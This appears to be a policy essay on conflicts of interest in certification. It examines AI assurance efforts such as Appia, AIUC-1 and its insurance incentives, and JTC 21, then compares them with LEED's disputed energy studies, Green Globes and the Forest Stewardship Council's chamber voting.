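The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched the Appia Foundation in June. Appia plans to turn broad standards, such as ISO's, into detailed criteria that an assessor can check. Its thirteen announced members are all companies. They include the AI developers OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and large industrial firms, such as Siemens and Ericsson, that build AI into their products.

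Some members hope to sell services that depend on assessments. Nemko tests and certifies products. Lloyd's *Armilla AI* describes Armilla as an insurance agent that deals only in AI liability, and Armilla's chief executive said that shared criteria make AI systems more insurable. These firms need customers to trust the assessments, so they have some reason to resist very weak criteria. But they also need many companies to seek assessment, which gives them little reason to want criteria that few can meet.

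Appia's most distinctive idea is that evidence should pass down the supply chain. If OpenAI shows that a model meets the criteria, a bank that builds a loan adviser on the model can reuse that evidence and have only its own additions assessed. This would avoid a lot of duplicated work. It would also make the criteria for models unusually influential, because a lenient one would affect every product built on an approved model. Three of the companies helping to write those criteria would also supply the models.

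OpenAI's Ann O'Leary said Appia could help turn emerging practices at the frontier of AI into open specifications. That is a sensible place to start, since outsiders often don't know what is feasible. But the specifications may only describe what the leading developers already do. A useful early test will be whether any founding member has to change a product or practice to conform.

The Linux Foundation calls Appia neutrally governed. Outsiders can read the published criteria and complain about them, but neutrality depends on who can vote, how much a vote costs and whether the people affected by loan or hiring decisions get a vote.

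### What developers want from outside assessors

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI formed in 2023, has described three ways its members use third-party assessments. An outside assessor may confirm a developer's work by repeating the tests or checking the reasoning. It may use its own methods to check whether the developer's safety claims still hold, a purpose the Forum calls robustness. Or it may supplement the developer's staff when they lack time or specialist knowledge.

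These differences affect the assessor's independence. Only the robustness work gives the assessor much design authority, to use a term that Adan and colleagues applied to African evaluators. An assessor who confirms results works within the developer's framework and could miss a danger that the framework leaves out. Supplementary work is closer to ordinary contracting. A developer could truthfully say that outsiders had assessed its model when they had only helped to run its tests.

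The Forum holds that outside assessments complement internal safety work but cannot replace it. This is reasonable, because a developer's staff know the system best and can fix what they find. The Forum's view that developers should decide the timing and depth of outside assessments is more questionable. It suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous capability threshold. But the developer usually judges how far away the model is, and an outside assessor might catch a mistake in that judgement. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra, which showed how much a developer's choice of timing can limit an assessment.

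### Company seats on official committees

Companies also influence the committees that write official standards. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is writing standards to support the European Union's AI Act. A company that follows the finished standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law. The committee's choices will therefore matter far more than those of a consortium whose benchmark companies are free to ignore.

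Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 in January 2025, of whom 55% came from companies or consultancies and fewer than one in ten from civil society. The count is useful partly because official information is scarce. Roberts and Ziosi note in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that, for many standards bodies, very little public data exists on who proposed or drafted a standard. Outside researchers therefore have to piece together who the members are and whom they represent. Consultants are especially hard to classify because their clients may be companies, governments or charities.

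A headcount is also a poor measure of power. National standards bodies cast the formal votes on European standards, not individual experts or their employers. Someone who drafts the text and attends every meeting may have more influence than ten members who rarely speak. The count supports the claim that companies are heavily represented, but not that they weakened a requirement. Showing that would require comparing successive drafts with the comments companies submitted.

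JTC 21 has safeguards that consortia often lack. The AI Act calls for balanced representation of interests in standard-setting, and EU law requires the European standards organisations to help small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups take part. The EU pays for some of these groups' work. They can comment on drafts but do not vote on the final standard. A national standards body can appeal a committee decision it objects to. These rules make participation easier, but large companies still have an advantage because they can pay someone to follow the drafting for years, which few consumer groups can afford.

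Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts, mainly about standards for fairness in language models. The experts credited the international standards bodies with strong reputations and robust procedures, but thought they struggled with speed, participation and questions of value. People inside these bodies also have an interest in promoting them, and one interviewee said that some of these people see every problem as a job for ISO.

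Companies have a good case for taking part in standards-setting. They know which tests are technically possible, and they can warn that a requirement would be very expensive and bring little benefit. They are also more likely to use a standard they helped write, and even a strict standard protects no one if companies don't use it. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees reported that few companies had adopted international AI standards, with ISO/IEC 42001 among the exceptions.

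Companies' expertise also lets them identify the clauses that would hurt them, and others on the committee may not notice when those clauses disappear. This is especially serious in AI, where much of the relevant knowledge stays with the developers. One compromise would let companies help design a test but leave the pass mark to people whose employers have no products to be graded. The cardiologists' rule on conflicted panellists works similarly, and forest certification schemes have tried giving different interests separate voting chambers.

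Roberts and Ziosi propose a different division of labour, in which formal bodies deal with well-established issues and work with newer, faster institutions on detailed technical specifications. They mention MLCommons and the Frontier Model Forum among the organisations already producing documents that function like standards. This arrangement would probably produce better tests sooner. But AILuminate's reference model shows that a technical detail can decide who passes, so the faster institutions would also need rules on the balance of interests.

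### Who does what in AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which are systems that act for a user, such as by issuing refunds or writing code. AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Fortune, 2025). By September 2026 it had raised about €47 million in total, according to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*.

To earn a certificate, an agent goes through about 5,000 tests modelled on real failures and known attacks, such as attempts to extract private data. An auditor also examines the company's policies and controls. The certificate lasts a year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. Schellman (2026), the first authorised auditor, says it collects the audit evidence and writes the reports, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. BSI now offers AIUC-1 audits too.

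AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, described the business in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a November 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host, Nathan Labenz, disclosed that he had invested in AIUC. Companies that build AI agents pay a yearly fee of roughly five to six figures. AIUC also planned to act as a managing general agent, a firm that arranges policies on behalf of insurers, and the insurers would pay it according to how profitable the policies were.

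| Step | Who does it | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | AIUC, with advice from buyers, researchers and certified companies | AIUC's investors and income |
| Accrediting auditors | AIUC | Not a separate source of independence, since AIUC needs auditors to expand |
| Auditing policies and controls | Schellman, BSI or another auditor that the company chooses | The company seeking the certificate |
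| Testing the agent and issuing the certificate | AIUC | The company seeking the certificate |
| Arranging insurance | AIUC | Insurers, depending on profits |
| Paying claims | Insurers | Premiums and the insurers' own capital |

In the kettle example at the start, four separate organisations wrote the standard, tested the product, certified it and checked the certifier. AIUC does at least part of all four jobs. ANAB, an outside body, accredits Schellman's work on ISO/IEC 42001, but AIUC itself accredits Schellman for AIUC-1. The security executive Lenny Zeltser adds in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent". The company seeking certification therefore decides which agent to submit and which tools and data flows the certificate covers, and a buyer could easily assume that it covers more.

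Dattani said that AIUC worked closely with its smallest customer, which had two or three employees, to put the required security measures in place and fix problems that testing had found. ISO/IEC 17065 forbids certifiers to offer this kind of consultancy. A tiny start-up may well need the help, and its agent is presumably safer as a result, but AIUC could send such customers to an unconnected adviser instead.

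### Does an insurer want accurate ratings?

Labenz asked the founders how they would avoid the fate of the credit rating agencies, which had an incentive to please the companies that paid them. Kvist answered that the agencies stood to lose little money when their ratings proved wrong, whereas insurance would give AIUC "skin in the game", because if it certified bad agents, claims would rise and its income from insurers would fall. He cited Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers funded to test electrical products when badly wired houses were burning down.

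The argument is a good one for an insurer that pays for the harm. AIUC's position is weaker, as a simple model shows. Let F be the yearly certificate fee, P the insurance premium, and s AIUC's share of the profit on the policy. Let H be the harm the agent is likely to cause in a year, and c the fraction of that harm the policy covers. Ignoring AIUC's costs and its future business, certifying the agent brings in

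F + s(P − cH).

AIUC gains from certifying the agent whenever this is above zero, which means whenever

H < (P + F/s) / c.

With invented figures, a premium of $100,000 and, where there is one, a certificate fee of $50,000, the limits look like this:

| Arrangement | Yearly harm at which certifying stops paying |
|---|---|
| Insurer takes all the profit or loss, covers all the harm and earns no certificate fee | $100,000 |
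| The same insurer covers a quarter of the harm | $400,000 |
| AIUC earns the fee and 20% of the profit; the policy covers all the harm | $350,000 |
| AIUC earns the fee and 20% of the profit; the policy covers a quarter of the harm | $1.4 million |
| The company buys a certificate but no insurance | No limit |

Small coverage, excluded risks and certificate income each weaken the incentive, and they compound one another. The last row matters most, because a company can hold a certificate without insurance, and a lenient verdict then costs AIUC nothing directly. In February 2026, AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) announced the first live policy backed by AIUC-1. In the interview the previous November, Kvist had said that customers were already paying for certification, while Dattani described the insurance arrangement as still to come. So for at least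 a few months, AIUC sold certificates without the financial stake that was meant to discourage lenient verdicts.

The model is too favourable to AIUC in one respect. Dattani said that AIUC would earn much less or nothing after large losses, but he did not suggest that it would have to repay the insurers. If its share of a year's profits would have been $100,000, a loss that wipes out those profits costs AIUC $100,000, and so does a loss a hundred times larger. Its commission therefore gives it a reason to prevent ordinary failures but hardly any extra reason to prevent a disaster.

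Kvist's stronger reply is that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses, which would put it out of business. Insurers are unusually well placed to judge a certificate, because they see the claims and lose money when it misleads them. They could do for AIUC what sceptical users do in Lerner and Tirole's model. But this works only if claims arrive soon and often enough to reveal a lenient certifier. An invented refund policy will probably lead to a complaint within weeks, but a rare catastrophe gives insurers no early warning.

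The amount of cover also looks modest beside some possible losses. A policy from Chaucer and Armilla (2026) offers limits of $25 million or more per organisation for AI liability. A solar company is seeking at least $110 million from Google over false statements in its AI search summaries. A $25 million limit would cover less than a quarter of such a claim, even if the claim succeeded in full and fell within the policy.

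AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard liability policies, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that other insurers cap AI payouts below a policy's overall limit. Insurers worry most that a fault in one widely used model will lead to thousands of claims at once. If they excluded that risk, nobody with money at stake would be checking whether AIUC's tests catch such faults.

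An insurer's interest in accuracy is also different from an interest in safety, because the insurer can profit from a risky agent by charging a higher premium. A buyer who sees only a certificate can't tell whether the agent was cheap or expensive to insure. The consultant Mark Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, writes that "the premium becomes the audit". If so, companies should publish the premium, the limit and the exclusions beside the certificate, because buyers would learn more from them than from a pass.

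LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance instead of letting them pick their own auditors. Insurers would then risk their own capital on their assessments. This model is closer to the early Underwriters Laboratories, and it keeps the useful part of AIUC's argument without the yearly fee that the assessed company pays. The limits on coverage would remain. AIUC could move partway towards this model by requiring every certified company to buy a minimum amount of insurance and by publishing the share of its income that comes from certificates.

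AIUC has also argued for more assurance and insurance. In July 2026 it published a report, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, that found over 90% of insurers' AI exposure is in conventional policies that mostly don't price it. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) notes that some in the industry considered such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. AIUC was more restrained in its *Response to Consultation* for the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. It recommended outside assessments in some cases and used AIUC-1 controls as an example, but said the rules need not require any particular certification framework.

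### A rating firm's rules for rating firms

AIQA (2026), a Chicago firm that sells ratings of how well companies govern their AI, has published six principles for judging firms like itself. Under these principles, an assurance provider should be independent, measurable, auditable, comparable, continuously updated and accountable. AIQA says that no existing framework sets out when third-party verification is trustworthy. This overlooks ISO/IEC 17065, which has done so for certifiers since 2012, and AEF-1, which appeared five months before AIQA's principles.

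Two of the principles, independence and accountability, are demanding. Independence means that an evaluator has no commercial entanglement with the organisations it evaluates, which on a plain reading would rule out the company-pays model and therefore AIUC-1. AIQA names the law firm Vedder as its first commercial client, and if Vedder paid for a rating of itself, AIQA would also have to explain why that payment was not an entanglement. Accountability requires independent oversight of a provider's methods. AIQA could show that it is committed to this by naming an outside body that can overrule it.

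## LEED and Green Globes: green building bodies that promote their own ratings

AIUC and the AI consortia are too new to show whether a body that gains from its own rating ends up distorting it, but green building has a longer record. LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design) has rated buildings since 2000, and the non-profit that writes it, the US Green Building Council (USGBC), has spent much of that time persuading people to use it. Researchers can also check its ratings against energy bills, a better test than anyone yet has for an AI certificate.

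Architect's *The Green Giant* traces USGBC to 1993, when developers had begun to boast of green buildings and nobody could independently verify or compare the claims. By about 2007 USGBC had certified roughly 800 projects and wanted to certify 100,000 commercial buildings within three years.

### How a building earns its rating

LEED awards points to buildings, and a new building could earn up to 69 under version 2.2, which was current during the dispute described below. *AIA Deconstructs Green-Building Standards* (Bowen, 2008) lists 17 points for energy and atmosphere, 15 for the indoor environment, 14 for the site, 13 for materials, five for water and five for innovation. Easy access to public transport earned one point. A building needed 26 points to be rated Certified, 33 for Silver, 39 for Gold and 52 for Platinum.

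The categories other than energy add up to exactly 52 points, so a building that met LEED's compulsory prerequisites could have reached Platinum without earning any energy points. Probably none did, and in 2007 USGBC began to require at least two points for energy efficiency. Still, the system gave designers a lot of freedom to pursue the points that suited them.

Later versions raised the total to 110 points. GBCI's *LEED Certification Review Report* for a student centre at the University of South Florida St. Petersburg shows that reviewers awarded 61 points, including 20 of the 26 available for the site, and denied two. The building earned a Gold rating with one point more than it needed.

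Reviewers work mainly from documents. According to BuildingGreen, LEED's systems for new buildings award energy points for designers' predictions made before anyone moves in, and only the version for existing buildings is based on actual operation. Even honest predictions can be badly wrong. A National Academies review of 26 studies includes one in which more than half of LEED projects missed their predicted energy use by over 25%, with slightly more doing better than predicted than worse.

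### Who earns money from LEED

USGBC had revenue of $41.2 million in 2023, according to ProPublica's *U S Green Building Council Inc*, which summarises its tax filings. About 83% came from programme services, which include membership dues, courses and events. Donations and royalties supplied most of the rest. Revenue rose to $50.3 million in 2024, according to Lucido Data's *US GREEN BUILDING COUNCIL INC*. USGBC sold its large annual conference, Greenbuild, in 2013, which probably explains most of the $34.5 million it made from selling assets that year.

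Fees for rating buildings go to GBCI (now Green Business Certification Inc.), a related organisation that USGBC set up in January 2008 to take over certification and the exams for LEED professionals. Civic Intelligence's *Green Building Certification Institute* breaks down GBCI's 2024 revenue of $77.5 million from its tax filing. Applicants' fees provided about four-fifths of it, with $50.8 million from certification and $11.1 million from registration of new projects. Professional credentials brought in another $6.5 million. ProPublica's *Green Business Certification Inc* gives revenue of $36.2 million for 2011, less than half the 2024 figure.

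The credentials also give other people a stake in LEED. By 2007 more than 35,000 architects, engineers and consultants had taken USGBC's course to become accredited, and 80 more were taking the exam every working day. A person who has paid to become a LEED expert will probably recommend LEED to clients, and will be unhappy if a city adopts a different rating.

### What splitting off GBCI changed

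The split made the certifier a separate legal body with its own board. GBCI's 2024 filing lists all six of its directors as independent, and its policy requires directors, officers and committee members to abstain from matters where they have a conflict. GBCI paid outside firms $12.8 million in 2024 to do much of the reviewing. Because GBCI hires these firms, a developer cannot look for a lenient reviewer or threaten to move its next project to another one. On this point LEED is better protected than AIUC-1, under which the company picks its own auditor.

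The split left the two organisations under the same management. In 2024 USGBC's chief executive, Peter Templeton, also ran GBCI, though without a vote on its board. Until that September, USGBC's board appointed GBCI's chief executive and only consulted GBCI's chair. The two boards then agreed to decide together on hiring, reviewing and dismissing the chief executive, which gave GBCI's directors a real say for the first time. But the chief executive still has to promote LEED in one job and supervise its certifier in the other. USGBC's board must approve any change to GBCI's articles of incorporation. At the end of 2024 each organisation owed the other about $11 million.

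The two organizations have also shared leaders. George Bandy, GBCI's vice-chair in 2024, had chaired USGBC's board ten years earlier. USGBC's board had six directors in 2023, down from at least 15 in 2015. The tax filings do not list directors' employers, so they do not show how many directors work for firms that seek LEED ratings.

GBCI's stated mission is to recognise excellence independently "while promoting adoption" of better building practices. These aims usually agree, but they conflict when a reviewer must decide a doubtful point. GBCI charges for the review whatever the result, so it loses no money immediately by refusing one building. A reputation for refusing many would reduce future applications and USGBC's influence. To satisfy ISO's impartiality rules for certifiers, a body in GBCI's position would have to show how it controls the risks of shared management. The outside accreditation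 of GBCI's professional exams does not cover its building reviews.

Howard, a former USGBC vice-president who oversaw LEED's early development, says that a successful rating tool must be promoted until its market finds it indispensable. He also recalls that LEED's staff tried to help projects gain all the credits they deserved, rather than only policing them. This is a decent way to treat applicants, most of whom are presumably honest, but an organisation that wants applicants to return would also be expected to treat them this way.

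### The 2008 energy study

In January 2007 USGBC invited the owners of all 552 buildings certified under version 2 of LEED for new construction to share their energy bills. It had hired the New Buildings Institute (NBI), a non-profit, to analyse the bills, with support from the US Environmental Protection Agency. According to Architect's *Promise vs. Performance*, the study began when USGBC asked how it could improve the rating system without knowing what was wrong with it. USGBC deserves credit for asking, since it promotes LEED and the answer might have embarrassed it.

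*Green Building Performance Evaluation* describes Turner and Frankel's study for NBI. Owners of 121 buildings, or 22%, supplied a full year of data, which NBI checked for plausibility but did not audit. NBI divided each building's annual energy use by its floor area and compared the results with a national survey of commercial buildings. The median LEED building used 69,000 British thermal units (Btu) per square foot, 24% less than the national average of 91,000. After making two other comparisons, Turner and Frankel concluded that LEED buildings did 25–30% better than the benchmarks. Energy use per square foot varied widely; even among ordinary buildings such as offices and schools, the worst used five times as much as the best.

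When NBI announced the results, as reported in ACHR News' *Study Shows LEED Buildings Provide Anticipated Energy Savings* (2008), it gave the average and then warned that some buildings had done much worse. USGBC was less careful. In FloorDaily's *USGBC Says Studies Validate Green Performance* (2008), it said the study had "validated" that certified buildings outperform conventional ones and had demonstrated a correlation between higher LEED levels and larger savings. Turner and Frankel did find larger savings at higher levels, but they cautioned in their paper that most differences between groups of buildings were too small, given how much results varied, to be statistically significant.

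The difference between these statements is the best evidence in this case that promotion affected what the public heard, but it does not show that USGBC's money affected NBI's figures. To find that out, someone without USGBC funding had to analyse the same bills.

### One set of bills, several answers

NBI gave summary data to outsiders, including critics. Guy Newsham and two colleagues at the National Research Council Canada, a government body, reanalysed the data in 2009. They excluded 21 laboratories, data centres and other heavy energy users, as NBI had done for most of its results, and matched each remaining building with one in the national survey of similar type, size, age and climate. According to the National Academies, LEED buildings used 18–39% less energy per square foot on average, depending on how closely the researchers matched them. But 28–35% of LEED buildings used more than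 their match, and a building's LEED level was not significantly related to its energy use.

John Scofield, a physicist at Oberlin College, objected to the averages. Scofield (2009), in *Do LEED-certified buildings save energy?*, took the 35 offices in the data and kept the matches that Newsham's team had chosen for them. If building j uses e_j units of energy per square foot and has a floor area of A_j, there are two ways to average N buildings:

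Counting each building equally: (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_N) / N

Counting each square foot equally: (A_1e_1 + A_2e_2 + … + A_Ne_N) / (A_1 + A_2 + … + A_N)

Multiplying the second figure by total floor area gives the total energy the buildings used. The same calculation works for the first figure only if all the buildings are the same size.

A hypothetical pair of LEED buildings shows how much the result can depend on whether buildings are counted equally or weighted by floor area. The first has 10,000 square feet and uses 50 units of energy per square foot, while a conventional building of the same size uses 100. The second has 190,000 square feet and uses 95 units per square foot, while its conventional equivalent uses 90. If the buildings are counted equally, the LEED pair averages 72.5 units per square foot and the conventional pair 95, a saving of 24%. But the LEED pair uses 18.55 million units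 in total and the conventional pair 18.1 million, so the LEED buildings use about 2% more.

Similarly, 12 of the 35 real offices used more energy per square foot than their matches, and these were mostly large buildings, with 68% of the floor space. The average saving was 30% when each building counted equally, which was statistically significant, but 4% when each square foot counted equally, which was not.

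Scofield also argued for counting source energy, which includes the fuel lost in generating and delivering electricity. He estimated that supplying a building with one unit of electricity takes about three units of energy. A building that replaces a gas boiler with electric heating can therefore show lower energy use on its bills without burning less fuel overall. By this measure, the 32 offices with enough data saved 3%, which was again not significant.

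| Analysis | Buildings | Comparison | Energy use of LEED buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and Frankel | All 121 | LEED median with national mean | 24% lower |
| Turner and Frankel | 35 offices | LEED median with national mean | 33% lower |
| Newsham and colleagues | Up to 100, without heavy users | Matched buildings, each counted equally | 18–39% lower |
| Scofield | 35 offices | Matched buildings, each square foot counted equally | 4% lower, not significant |
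| Scofield | 32 offices | The same, using source energy | 3% lower, not significant |

Critics could have used a harsher figure, because the mean energy use of all 121 LEED buildings was higher than the national mean. It would have been true to say that LEED buildings used more energy than ordinary ones, but unfair, because the two samples contained different mixes of buildings. Laboratories made up 8% of the LEED sample and less than 2% of the national survey, according to New Buildings Institute's reply to critics, *Energy Performance of LEED for New Construction Buildings* (2015). Another version of Scofield's analysis, *Re-evaluation of the NBI LEED Energy Consumption Study*, also attributes the difference largely to the mix of building types.

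NBI's reply is weaker on two other complaints. It defended the median as less sensitive to extreme buildings, which is right, but conceded that comparing a LEED median with a national mean was imprecise. A few very wasteful buildings raise a mean but barely change a median, so the comparison tends to favor whichever side uses the median. NBI also argued that the volunteers' buildings resembled other LEED buildings in size, type and region. That does not rule out bias, because owners with embarrassing energy bills may have been less likely to volunteer, even if their buildings were otherwise similar. NBI's better argument is that many of the missing owners had no separate meter.

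Scofield's method is the right one for judging whether LEED reduces the country's energy use. Newsham's is better for judging what happened at a typical certified building, which a tenant choosing an office may reasonably care about more. Scofield's result is much less precise than the title of his paper ("Not really...") suggests. Because a few very large buildings dominate the total, his standard errors are consistent with anything from a saving of about 26% to an increase of about 18%. The data do not show a saving in total energy use, but they could easily have missed a worthwhile one.

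The answers differ mostly because the researchers chose different averages and kinds of energy. Funding does not explain the disagreement well, since Newsham's team worked for a government research body and broadly confirmed the average that USGBC's contractor had found. Readers can see why the answers differ because NBI shared its data, but METR's readers cannot examine most of the evidence that Anthropic removed from its November report.

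### Later studies and the current version

Later results also depended heavily on what the green buildings were compared with. In a 2010 study summarised by the National Academies, researchers at a US government laboratory examined 22 green federal buildings, 13 of them LEED-certified. The buildings used 25% less energy than the national average for offices but only 10% less than the regional averages of the agency that ran them. The researchers concluded that "the baselines selected for performance comparison are what define the study findings". A study of the US Navy found that seven of its 11 LEED buildings used less electricity than similar uncertified Navy buildings, but one of the other four used three times as much.

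USGBC later publicised a sample of 195 buildings that used 47% less energy than average, according to BuildingGreen's *USGBC Boasts Top Energy Scores for LEED Buildings*. The difference is large enough that readers should ask how the buildings came to be in the sample.

Evidence from owners who hold records on all their buildings is more persuasive. A Carnegie Mellon University study of US federal buildings, using data from 1990 to 2019, found that LEED-certified buildings used no less energy than the others, Building Design+Construction reports. The researchers suggested that owners may trade energy savings for other LEED goals, which the points system allows. The National Research Council Canada, after adding a field study of its own, did find lower average energy use in LEED buildings, although many individual buildings fell short of expectations, Energy Manager reports.

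Together, these studies make it likely that many certified buildings save some energy, but they don't justify promising savings from any particular building. They are also weak evidence that Gold buildings reliably use less energy than Silver ones.

USGBC has responded by requiring more measurement in LEED v5, launched in April 2025. New buildings must have energy meters, and their owners must report energy use. A new building still normally receives its certification level before it has a year of energy bills, so its level depends on predictions, but the version for existing buildings scores measured performance. Compulsory reporting could end the reliance on owners who volunteer data, but USGBC would have to let outsiders analyse all the results rather than publish only the favourable ones.

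### Green Globes

The Green Building Initiative (GBI), a non-profit in Portland, Oregon, offers Green Globes, LEED's main American rival. Green Globes scores buildings out of 1,000 points and awards one to four globes, starting at 35% of the total. GBI marketed it as an online system with less paperwork than LEED. Green Globes received extensive funding from the vinyl, chemical and wood industries, which had reasons to dislike LEED. *The Green Giant* reports that this funding made many environmentalists suspicious of Green Globes.

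GBI nevertheless had the better formal credentials. Both organisations said they had developed their systems by consensus, but the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) had approved only GBI's process. ANSI requires a standards developer to balance the interests on the committee that votes on a standard, to answer objections and to hear appeals. These rules barely cover who finances the developer or who sits on its board. An industry can therefore fund an organisation whose committee follows every rule, and outsiders can still doubt whether it would publish a standard that its donors strongly opposed.

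The American Institute of Architects compared the systems in 2008 and officially took no side. According to Bowen, it found that Green Globes often only encouraged what LEED required. LEED gave credit for wood from the Forest Stewardship Council, while Green Globes also accepted the timber industry's preferred label, which had looser rules. Green Globes did better in one respect, because it analyzed materials' environmental effects over their whole life, which LEED did not do at the time.

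LEED's critics had a point about wood and chemicals, most clearly in the dispute over vinyl (PVC). A pilot version of LEED for commercial interiors gave a credit for avoiding PVC. Howard writes that USGBC's own expert panel found PVC no more damaging to health or the environment, across its main uses, than the alternatives. Many members still passionately opposed it. Versions 2 and 3 gave no credit for avoiding toxic ingredients, but version 4 added credits for reporting them, which Howard regards as putting members' wishes ahead of science. He thinks members' loyalty to the Forest Stewardship Council made the wood dispute similarly hard to settle.

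Howard is partial to LEED, which makes his criticism of it more credible. If he is right, USGBC's members pulled its standard away from the evidence because of their convictions, without any industry paying them to. The usual safeguards against conflicts of interest would not have caught this, because disclosure forms cover only money and jobs.

In 2006 the US General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's landlord, called LEED the "most appropriate and credible" system available. Ward Hubbell, who ran GBI, said the ruling "didn't help". Six states and a couple of federal agencies already accepted Green Globes as an alternative. In 2013 GSA recommended both systems and let agencies choose. Howard describes LEED's opponents as spending heavily to reduce its influence with governments, which he considers a rating system's most important customers.

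The choice between LEED and Green Globes let builders engage in the kind of forum shopping that Lerner and Tirole modelled. Howard fears that users will choose the cheapest and easiest rating until the public dismisses every rating as greenwash. He proposes a single definition of green building, which would benefit USGBC. A monopoly would remove the lenient rival, but it would also remove the pressure to improve. Hubbell notes that LEED began moving its paperwork online soon after Green Globes appeared.

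Howard counted fewer than 350 certified projects for Green Globes after ten years, compared with more than 60,000 for LEED. Customers may have trusted LEED more or just heard of it first. Hubbell thought many people mistook USGBC for a federal agency. GSA's verdict and the environmentalists' suspicion are better evidence than these counts that GBI's donors damaged its reputation. Neither shows that buildings rated by Green Globes perform worse, and it is quite possible that they don't.

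### LEED as a model for AI certificates

In July 2026 the Digital Trust Council published a proposal for certifying AI systems, modeled partly on LEED. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that companies that invest in safety and fairness cannot prove it to buyers, so the market does not reward them. They admire how LEED turns performance in many areas into four levels that non-experts can understand. Under the proposal, an AI system that did well on safety and transparency but had no long-term evidence of benefit could earn an entry-level certificate, and its developer would know what to work on next.

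Tiers give a company a reason to keep improving after it has passed, which a single pass mark does not. But they are useful only if a higher tier means better results, and on energy LEED's levels did not reliably do this. Partial credit is also riskier for AI. A building that saves water but uses too much energy is still a partial success, while a chatbot that helps people make weapons should not be certified at any level, however well it explains itself. Papakonstantinou and colleagues partly allow for this by wanting risk controls underneath the tiers. Those controls would need to be strict minimums, and good scores elsewhere should not make up for missing one.

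The analogy also holds for demand from large buyers. The proposal takes this lesson mainly from SOC 2, a data security audit standard that spread because business customers insisted on it. LEED's history supports the lesson too, since government clients did much to establish the rating. The proposal would do well to include a warning from that history as well. Once companies need a certificate to sell to the government, those that can't get it have good reason to pay for a rival one. AI developers are far richer than the vinyl industry, and a government that accepts several AI certificates will need its own way to check that they are equally strict.

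Papakonstantinou and colleagues complain that AI evaluation relies on tests before release and neglects what happens afterwards. That makes LEED a strange choice of model, because its rating for new buildings awards energy points for predicted performance. LEED would also struggle to meet their demand for a certifier with no conflict of interest, since GBCI earns most of its income from applicants and has shared a chief executive with the body that promotes the rating.

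The biggest weakness of the analogy is that AI systems can change much faster than buildings. A building's walls, windows and boiler stay much the same for years. An AI developer can replace a model overnight, and a business using it can change its instructions or connect it to new data without changing the model. Papakonstantinou and colleagues recognise that systems drift after release and want continuing evaluation. AIUC's quarterly tests partly meet this need, but a system could change several times between them. A certificate for AI should therefore name the exact version and set-up that the certifier examined, and lapse when the developer makes a substantial change.

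Buildings' energy use is also metered. Researchers argued for years about LEED's energy savings even though they all accepted the same unit of energy and could work from the same bills. There is no comparable measure of whether an AI system is trustworthy, so if an AI certifier exaggerated its results as USGBC did in 2008, a sceptic like Scofield would have much less data to recalculate.

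## Forest labels: board composition and public trust

LEED's dispute over wood was largely a dispute between two forest labels. Environmental groups and their allies founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), whose certified wood earned credit under LEED. The American timber industry responded with its own label, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). Both set rules for logging and replanting, and let certified paper and timber carry their mark. Together they cover a third of the commercially harvested timberland in the United States, according to *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott, 2020). Because both certify the same products, comparing them is an unusually direct way to see how a standards body's founders and board affect its rules.

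### FSC's three chambers

FSC has more than 1,000 members, including timber companies, NGOs and Indigenous peoples' organisations. Each joins an economic, social or environmental chamber. According to FSC, each chamber holds a third of the vote, split equally between members from the global North and South. Within each half, organisations hold 90% of the vote and individuals 10%. Members meet every three years to vote on policy, and they elect the board that governs FSC between meetings.

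FSC's *Voting at the GA 2025* sets three conditions for passing a motion. Members with more than half of each chamber's voting power must take part. The motion must win a majority of the votes cast in each chamber and two-thirds of the votes cast overall. Abstentions count towards the quorum but not towards the result.

Suppose the economic chamber has 600 members and the other chambers have 200 each (these numbers are invented). Every member votes, and votes within a chamber count equally.

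| Motion | Economic | Social | Environmental | In favour, counting heads | In favour, by chamber weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosen limits on logging | 100% | 30% | 20% | 70% | 50% | Fails |
| Publish every audit in full | 45% | 90% | 95% | 64% | 77% | Fails in the economic chamber |
| Publish a summary of every audit | 60% | 80% | 75% | 67% | 72% | Passes |
| A change with mild support everywhere | 55% | 60% | 55% | 56% | 57% | Fails the two-thirds test |

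If FSC gave each member an equal vote, the companies could loosen the logging limits with a few allies, even under a two-thirds rule. The chambers prevent this, but they also let companies block the second motion, which has far more weighted support than the first. Half of one chamber's vote, or a sixth of the total, can block any motion, so the northern members of the economic chamber could do it alone if they voted together. If barely half of a chamber takes part, about a twelfth of FSC's total voting power is enough.

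Chamber voting therefore protects existing rules. At an assembly in Malaysia, FSC's members began reviewing plantation rules, which could have let more companies qualify. Eco-Business' *Debate over forest certification speaks of change, challenges* reports that some environmentalists feared for the label's reputation. A united environmental chamber could have vetoed any loosening put to a vote. The campaign group Earthsight wrote in *Key changes blocked by industry at "make or break" FSC meeting* that companies at a later assembly in Bali had stopped reforms without which FSC risked becoming obsolete.

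Delay would do more harm in AI than in forestry, because new models can make a test useless within months. An AI standards body with chambers could let each standard expire unless its members renewed it. A chamber that refused every revision would then lose the old version too. That would put pressure on companies that liked the old version, but it would suit a company that wanted no standard at all.

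### From trade association to separate board

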